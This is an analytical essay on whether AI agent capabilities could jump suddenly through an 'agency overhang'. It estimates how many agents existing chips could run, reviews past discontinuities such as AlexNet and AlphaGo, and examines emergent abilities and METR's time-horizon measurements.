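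The argument from the cortex shows that a powerful learning method is possible, but not that it is simple to get right. Evolution had a very long time to tune the brain's starting structure, its drives and the order in which it develops, and a child still takes years to become competent. Researchers who found the central principle might need long trial and error to work out the rest, with results improving visibly along the way. The compute estimate could also be wrong if the new design, like some earlier advances, works well only at large scale.

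Evidence from language models can hardly settle the matter. Byrnes could accept every result so far about steady progress and small gains from scaffolds, since they concern a design that he expects to be superseded. Only his prediction of a plateau can be tested now, and so far the evidence points against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up further.

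### Reusing models or reusing hardware

Herd and Byrnes both predict a jump in capability, but they differ on which existing resource it would draw on. Herd thinks added parts would let existing language models use knowledge and skill that now go unused, which is an agency overhang in Ladish's sense. Byrnes expects a new design that would learn mostly from scratch and make little use of the knowledge in language models. It would mainly reuse existing chips, so Byrnes is describing a version of the older hardware overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described.

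The difference affects who could cause the jump and who might see it coming. If Herd is right, it will most likely come from the companies with the best models or from anyone who downloads a strong model with public weights. Testers can look for warning signs by adding memory and planning to a current model and measuring the effect. If Byrnes is right, a small group with an ordinary budget could make the discovery. Those tests would then be examining the wrong systems, and testing even the best language model might not show how close the discovery was.

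Mixed cases are also possible. A new brain-like learner could read the output of language models, query them as tools, or use them to write its training code. It would reuse some of their knowledge that way, and might start out more capable than Byrnes's account requires.

### Doubts about the missing piece

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on LessWrong, rejects the premise that the ability is already in the language models. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis argues that the models work from a very large stock of memorised templates, so they look clever on questions similar to ones they have seen but do poorly when a task is far from any template. Ruthenis takes real agency to mean staying on target as a problem becomes less and less familiar. Ruthenis thought that language models in early 2025 were still about as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been, and expected reinforcement learning to help mainly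 where a program could check the answers.

If so, today's models have no latent ability for a folder of notes or a better planner to release. The bear case is only against an overhang in these models. Ruthenis still expects a sudden and dangerous advance, probably in the 2030s, once somebody finds a different approach, which could be anything from a small change to the language-model design to something wholly new.

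Ruthenis's claim that nothing had changed since GPT-3.5 was too strong even when it was made, because METR's measured time horizons had already grown so much, and it looks weaker now. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index is a harder test than most. Agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Some of that gain came from stronger scaffolds. Defenders of the bear case can answer that the models simply have more templates, but no result could disprove that answer unless they say in advance which tasks no stock of templates could cover.

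The prediction about checkable answers has held up better, and it matches fairly well where Epoch and METR found the models strong and weak. The weakness may not be permanent, because developers have had less practice at scoring open-ended work, and the share of freelance projects that agents complete is rising from a low base.

Patel thinks continual learning could have enormous effects once it works, but expects people to see a broken version well before one that learns as a human does, because companies release products early. The results so far fit that expectation. Developers already sell agents that keep files of notes, and researchers can add facts to a model with much less forgetting than before, but neither method lets an agent get better at a job the way an employee does.

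Early versions would give people some time to react, though not necessarily much. A model that forgets a little with every update might be useless for month-long work at one rate of forgetting and useful at a slightly lower one. If each weekly update erased 11% of a skill, the model would keep about 63% of it after four weeks and under 1% after a year. At a loss of 1% a week, it would keep 59% after a year. Engineers could reduce the weekly loss gradually from 11% to 1%, while customers saw the tool suddenly become good enough to leave in charge of a project.

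## How many agents existing computers could run

If one of these changes turned an existing model into a capable agent, the computers already installed would limit how many copies could work at once. According to the overhang argument, that number would be large from the start, because training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it.

### From training to copies

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. A finished model doesn't need these adjustments, so generating a token takes only about 2N operations.

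A cluster of chips that trained the model in T seconds must have performed 6ND/T operations a second. Generating a token takes 2N operations, so the same cluster could generate 3D/T tokens a second. The model's size cancels out because a larger model needs more operations per token, but training it in the same time on the same amount of data also requires a proportionally larger cluster.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same cluster could then generate about 6.9 million tokens a second. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 139,000 agents.

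The formula also implies that later models will start with more copies. If a company uses 100 times more compute over the same period and splits the increase evenly between model size and data, D and the number of copies both rise tenfold. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as expecting such an increase, from 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5 to 30 million of GPT-6.

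### What lowers the number

The figure of 139,000 assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training, but they are usually less efficient. A chip can process a long passage all at once in training, but in generation it has to finish each token before starting the next, and it spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running models reach only 5–30% of their theoretical speed. If the training run reached 40%, the cluster in the example could run between 17,000 and 104,000 agents.

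Long contexts lower the number further. The model stores results for every token in an agent's prompt and reads them each time it writes another token. A chip with 60 gigabytes free for these results can serve 20 agents if each one's history fills 3 gigabytes, but only five if each history fills 12. Agents tend to have long histories because their prompts grow with every step. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of what the agents processed was text they had already seen. A chip's raw speed is therefore a poor guide to how many agents it can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, considers memory and communication between chips as well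 as raw speed.

Repeated attempts also use up capacity. If an agent needs ten tries to produce one usable result, 139,000 agents do the work of 13,900. If efficiency is also a quarter as high and each chip runs half as many agents, the cluster does the work of about 1,700.

### How much hardware there is

A large company has far more chips than it uses for any one training run. Researchers usually count these chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s because it can perform about 2.3 times as many operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The world's AI chips came to around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a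 year since 2022.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
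| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world total, although the two figures are from a few months apart. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Even a developer inside one of these companies can't use all of its chips. Google, for example, rents out many of its chips or assigns them to other work.

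### How many workers that makes

Counting agents doesn't show how much work they could do, because a model may need more or fewer tokens than a person for the same task. Epoch AI tried to convert tokens into workers. It estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day around September 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute generates about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure OpenAI's models were equivalent to 80 million people.

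But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the estimate falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, gives only about 100,000.

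The software-task method equates 139,000 agents running nonstop on the example cluster with between 75,000 and 750,000 workers, before allowing for inefficient chips or failed attempts. The workers in Epoch's estimate could also do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do. A jump in agency would widen that range of tasks without new chips, although longer tasks might take more tokens per hour of human work replaced.

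More recently, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents AI chips could run by the end of 2027. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027 and how many agents those chips could run. Stewart, in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports the result as 30–170 million agents on the most capable models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap one.

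Since an agent can run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, the agents on the most capable models would run for as many hours as roughly 140–720 million full-time employees work. This comparison counts all running time, including time spent on tasks the agents fail. The estimate covers the world's entire supply of computing hardware, much of which manufacturers have yet to ship, and Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay its use.

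Owners can also run fewer agents at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about very fast AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That forecast relied on large gains in software efficiency. Some efficiency gains have come from hardware instead. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips' better memory probably explains part of the difference.

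### How fast each kind of change could spread

Even with enough chips to run millions of agents, how quickly a new ability spreads would depend on what has to change. The table gives rough times, starting from when a developer knows what to do.

| Change | What the developer has to do | Time to reach existing users | Effect on the number of agents the same chips can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | Send out a software update | Hours or days | Falls if the scaffold calls the model more often |
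| More post-training | Train the existing model further, test it and replace the old version | Weeks | Little change, unless the model writes more before it acts |
| New architecture | Try the design at small scale, train a full model and adapt the software that runs it | Months | Depends on how much computation the design needs per token |

A scaffold is the quickest to distribute because the model stays the same and many people already have a program that can receive the update. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. But a scaffold can take much more computation to run. LATS, the search agent that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, used about 80 times as much per task as the bare model. If a new scaffold needed that much, the cluster that could run 139,000 ordinary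 agents could run the equivalent of about 1,700.

DeepSeek's figures give a rough idea of the computing time for the other two. On 2,000 chips, the 147,000 GPU-hours that produced R1 would take about three days, and pre-training the base model about eight weeks. Developers also need time for failed runs, data and testing, and safety problems can add more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models while staff secured the research systems.

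After post-training, a company can load the new model onto the chips that ran the old one. If the two are the same size, each token takes about the same amount of compute, and every customer's agent can improve within days. A design that needs training from scratch gives outsiders more time, at least if they know the training run is under way. Developers could shorten the wait by converting an existing model, as McLeish and colleagues did with looped layers. But running the whole stack of layers four times would take about four times as much compute per token, so the same chips could run only about a quarter as many agents.

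### Chips that are already busy

Strictly speaking, an overhang needs idle hardware, and there is little sign of that in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. It predicts that this will make the most capable models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller ones. A company that wanted to run a million additional agents would therefore have to take chips from some other use.

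Busy hardware limits the total number of agents, but it does little to slow the replacement of weak agents with strong ones. A company that already runs a million weak agents for its customers can run a million strong ones on the same chips, provided the strong agents need no more computation than the weak ones.

Companies can also reassign chips quickly. In August 2026, after signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips its research organisation assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it could in principle double what it devotes to running agents by stopping its research. Taking chips away from paying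 customers would be harder, since the company would lose revenue and might break contracts.

Beyond using its own compute, a developer with a very valuable agent could try to outbid other users for the roughly 70% of AI compute that the five leading developers don't use. However, Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less to bid for. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

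### What long runs cost

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, at $10 per million output tokens, could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, compared with the $50 to $100 the programmer might earn. Long runs cost more than this estimate suggests because the model repeatedly processes its history. An agent that takes 200 steps with an average prompt of 50,000 tokens reads 10 million tokens, even if it writes only 100,000. Storing the results of earlier processing lowers the cost but uses memory.

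In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

At $2,400 a day, using agents costs $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A million people using them at that rate would spend $600 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic was spending $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the million users would spend about 15 times as much. List prices presumably include a profit margin, so the comparison overstates the hardware required. Even so, such heavy use could not spread to millions of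 people at once.

Prices are falling fast, which weakens this limit over time. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, work that cost $2,400 in late 2026 would cost about $185 a year later. So far, people have responded to lower prices by using much more AI. For example, the value of agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

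### The people who check the work

Agents still need human help, and the supply of that help grows much more slowly than the supply of chips. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to the November count, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models.

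Suppose it takes a person half an hour to check what one agent produces in a day. Someone who spends eight hours a day checking can keep up with 16 agents, so the example cluster's 139,000 agents would need about 8,700 full-time checkers. In practice, Johnston and colleagues found that only a little over 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

Automatic tests can replace much of this checking where the task has a clear right answer. Agents can also review one another's work, but on open-ended tasks a reviewing agent may share the faults of the one it reviews and miss an error like GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding in Epoch's trial. A change that made agents better at catching such errors would improve their work and free the people who now check it, so the number of agents doing useful work could rise sharply without new chips.

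## How often AI progress has jumped

If developers closed an agency overhang suddenly, some measure of what agents can do would rise far above its earlier trend. AI Impacts calls such a rise a discontinuity, and its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if the height of the tallest crane had been increasing by two metres a year, and someone built a crane 20 metres taller than the trend predicted, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The figure depends on how the researcher draws the trend line, which takes judgment when there are only a few earlier data points.

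### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 37 technological trends. Grace (2020) reported that ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and that another five added between ten and a hundred years. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it.

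Ten large jumps in 37 trends probably overstates how common such jumps are, because the trends were not a random sample. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, and according to Discover, it paid members of the public for suitable examples. People presumably sent in cases that already looked abrupt. Many of the trends also cover long periods. If the records averaged 100 years, which is only a guess, the ten jumps would be spread over 3,700 years of data, and a trend would have about a 3% chance of a large jump in any given decade. The chance for a technology picked at random should be even lower. AI Impacts calls this base rate "extremely low" and was not persuaded that AI should exceed it, although it regards the question as open.

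Breaking a record also doesn't always have much wider effect. The *Great Eastern* was the largest ship yet built, but it failed as a passenger ship, and decades passed before anyone built a larger one.

The survey's threshold of ten years is much higher than an agency overhang would need. METR estimates that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take people about 3.5 minutes half the time. This task length, called the time horizon, has doubled about every 197 days since 2019 across leading models, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. A leap from 3.5 minutes to an eight-hour working day would take about seven doublings, or less than four years of progress. A ten-year leap would take GPT-4 to tasks of about 23,000 hours, more than a decade of full-time work. So the low base rate is good evidence against a ten-year leap, but little evidence about the smaller one that worried Ladish.

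### AlexNet, the transformer and AlphaGo

Most of the best-known advances in AI put progress less than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got a picture wrong if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet's was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's improvement would have taken a little over four years, so it put the contest about three years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts also found a discontinuity of less than ten years in this case. Neither estimate can be precise, because there were only two earlier contests.

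Most of AlexNet's ingredients were old. Yann LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a much larger network, some newer training methods and 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards of a model on sale since late 2010. A Swiss group had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with similar networks. The hardware had therefore been available for at most about two years before someone used it for this purpose. Others quickly copied the approach. Most entries in the 2013 contest used it, and Google built it into its photo search the same year.

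The transformer made a smaller jump at first. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a design for translation. Earlier programs mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words of a passage in parallel, which suits chips that do many calculations at once, and calculates how much each word should affect the others. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The previous record was 26.4, and scores had been rising by about two points a year, so the gain equaled roughly one year of progress.

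The saving in compute was more striking. A smaller transformer scored 27.3, also above the old record, with about one twenty-third of the compute used to train the previous record-holder. The largest transformer trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, so hardware was not an obstacle. But wide use took years. Google began using a transformer to interpret searches in late 2019, and ChatGPT brought the design to the general public in late 2022.

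AlphaGo made a larger jump. DeepMind, Google's AI company, combined an existing search method with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions, and the program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Elo points measure playing strength, and a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. DeepMind's first paper on AlphaGo rated it at 3,140, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program it tested, and 431 for GNU Go, which had been competitive in the mid-2000s. Go programs had gained about 1,500 points in roughly a decade, and AlphaGo added 1,200 more, or about eight years of progress at the earlier rate. The version rated 3,140 ran on 176 graphics processors, far more than earlier Go programs used but ordinary equipment for Google. On a single machine with eight, AlphaGo still rated 2,890, so the extra hardware accounts for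 only about a fifth of the gain. Rivals caught up fairly fast, and a program from the Chinese company Tencent was beating professionals by early 2017.

In late 2017, DeepMind followed it with AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone by playing against itself. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's own AI chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 Elo points, which is roughly what chess programs had been gaining each year. Closely related methods therefore produced about eight years' worth of progress in Go and one year's worth in chess.

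The likely reason is how much effort each game had already received. Small teams wrote the Go programs until a rich company took an interest, and one of the earlier programs, Crazy Stone, was largely the work of one researcher. Chess programs had already improved steadily for decades. Language-model agents in 2026 are more like chess programs, because several of the world's richest companies are competing to improve them. A jump of many years is therefore less likely on the tasks those companies already work on. Progress could still jump, as it did in Go, on open-ended work, which the companies have had less practice training agents to do.

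### A few large insights or many small ones

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a small team, or a single AI, could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the dispute was over whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. The fewer and larger the insights, the more someone could gain at once by finding the next one.

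Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build still better ones. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. The team had most of the key ideas years before anyone else, but it never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

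Yudkowsky thought that human brains were a better comparison. A species with somewhat better brains took over the world, and he attributed this mainly to feedback, with each gain in ability making the next easier. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a related argument that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA but have achieved very different things, which suggests that a nearly complete intelligence may become far more powerful when it gets "the last gear". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could bring a large gain. By contrast, AI companies are already trying hard to build capable agents, and should have found most of the easy gains.

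Research on language models offers a partial test. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes were responsible. They removed important innovations from a small model one at a time, and together these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, assessed from published work, explained less than another tenfold gain. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

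They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, while most of the other changes they tested had about the same effect at every size. After allowing for this, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer. The other change that matters more at larger scale is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which researchers at DeepMind worked out in 2022.

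A gain like this can arrive slowly. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a given result in a training run of 10¹⁸ operations, and its efficiency advantage doubles every time the run becomes ten times larger. At 10²⁵ operations, it would be 256 times as efficient as the old design. Even if the idea came in a single day, the benefit would grow over the years it takes companies to pay for larger runs.

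These results favor Yudkowsky on where efficiency gains came from and Hanson on how quickly people felt them. The finding depends on extrapolation, because nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of today's largest models. It also covers only pre-training, not the later methods that turned models into agents.

A future design as important as the transformer might deliver its benefits faster than the transformer did. In 2017, training runs were tiny by current standards, so most of the transformer's gain had to wait for more hardware. If somebody discovered an equally important design in 2026, a leading company could soon use it in a training run of around 10²⁵ operations and get most of the benefit in the first full-sized model. This hardware overhang makes Byrnes's scenario more plausible than the transformer's history alone would suggest. But researchers may still be slow to risk a large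 run on a design that looks unimpressive in small experiments.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. New ideas can therefore advance the frontier without a larger training run, so tracking chip purchases would give poor warning of a jump. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test their ideas.

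His account doesn't settle whether the ideas were large or small. According to Amodei, AI companies often find gains of 1.2 times and occasionally of 10 times, which suggests a mix of both. It takes almost 13 of the small gains, compounded, to equal one large gain, so the rare large ones could account for much of the total even if researchers spend most of their time on small ones.

### When steady improvement looks sudden

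Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then accuracy rose sharply. If agency emerged this way, a developer might train a slightly larger model and find that it could suddenly run a project.

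Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suggesting that the scoring may have produced many of the jumps. Exact-match scoring counts an answer only if every part of it is correct. If an answer has 20 tokens, and every tenfold increase in training compute halves the chance of getting each token wrong, the exact-match score can stay near zero and then rise steeply even though accuracy on each token improves steadily.

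| Training compute, relative to the smallest model | Chance of an error in each token | Share of tokens right | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion at every step, but a researcher who scored only whole answers would see almost no correct ones from the first two models and a rapid rise after that. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, scores rose smoothly instead of sharply. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

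This explanation is convincing for many published jumps, but the jumps still matter. A customer who needs a working program gets no benefit from one that is 95% correct. As the earlier calculation about step reliability showed, long tasks behave like long answers, so an agent can become useful quite suddenly while its error rate falls steadily. Testers can see the change coming if they track the error rate, but may miss it if they record only finished projects.

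Later work found that some jumps are more than a scoring effect. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes and compared them by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain level, and then they improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Olsson and colleagues (2022) had also seen small models learn, within a short stretch of training, to copy patterns from earlier in the text.

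Snell and colleagues (2024) linked emergence to latent capability in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning models that performed at chance on a task lowered the scale at which performance rose above chance. By tracking how this threshold moved with more fine-tuning data, they could sometimes predict an ability that would otherwise emerge in a model trained with up to four times as much compute. Light fine-tuning can thus give some warning that an ability is close, but the warning is short because each generation of models may use several times the compute of the last.

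### How the gap of 2023 narrowed

METR's time horizons are the best available record of how agents improved after Ladish's warning. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, and runs each agent on the same tasks six times. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. In the table below, the first and last figures come from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the rest come from METR's January 2026 revision.

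| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 2 seconds | Not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
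| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The largest apparent jump since 2023 is twelvefold, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but other models came out between them. Two of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had time horizons of roughly 20 to 40 minutes in the first version of METR's measure. No single release raised agents' horizons from minutes to a working day. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt had thought that rapid growth in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but the best model that month fell well short.

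Progress did speed up. The horizon doubled about every 197 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. If models had improved on GPT-4 at the 197-day pace, the best one in February 2026 would have had a horizon of about two and a half hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which put it about 15 months ahead of that slower trend. This lead is substantial as a measure of the overhang Ladish described, but models built it up over almost three years rather than in a sudden leap.

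The choice of tasks affects these numbers. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35–57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. This change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Evidence about base models supports part of Ladish's argument. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although nearly three years separate them. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If so, much of what a 2025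 agent needed could have been within reach of a 2023 base model, and developers took about two and a half years to elicit it.

That conclusion calls for some caution because two base models can predict code equally well and still differ in other ways, such as the kinds of text they learned from or how much they cost to run. The sample was also small, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens along the way, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

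Pre-training then began to improve much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 afterwards, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would bring about as much improvement as five years at the old one. The gain was spread over several models, so it looks more like a faster trend than a jump, but the difference would hardly matter to anyone planning on the old trend.

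Progress also appears to have sped up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the report found that capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and it attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The faster pace also may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that allows no outside tools.

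### Why the measurements are failing

Just as progress accelerated, METR's tasks became too easy to measure it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

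Opus 4.6 was less of a jump than this suggests. At the pace since 2023, going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 12 should have taken about five months, and Anthropic did it in two and a half. The interval for the 12-hour estimate was also wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 software tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. With so few tasks hard enough for it to fail, a little luck on two or three changes the estimate a lot.

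Longer tasks are also harder to time. In the January set, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new round of tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programs can't check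 such work, so METR needs people to grade it, and a rising time horizon on software tasks no longer measures agency in general.

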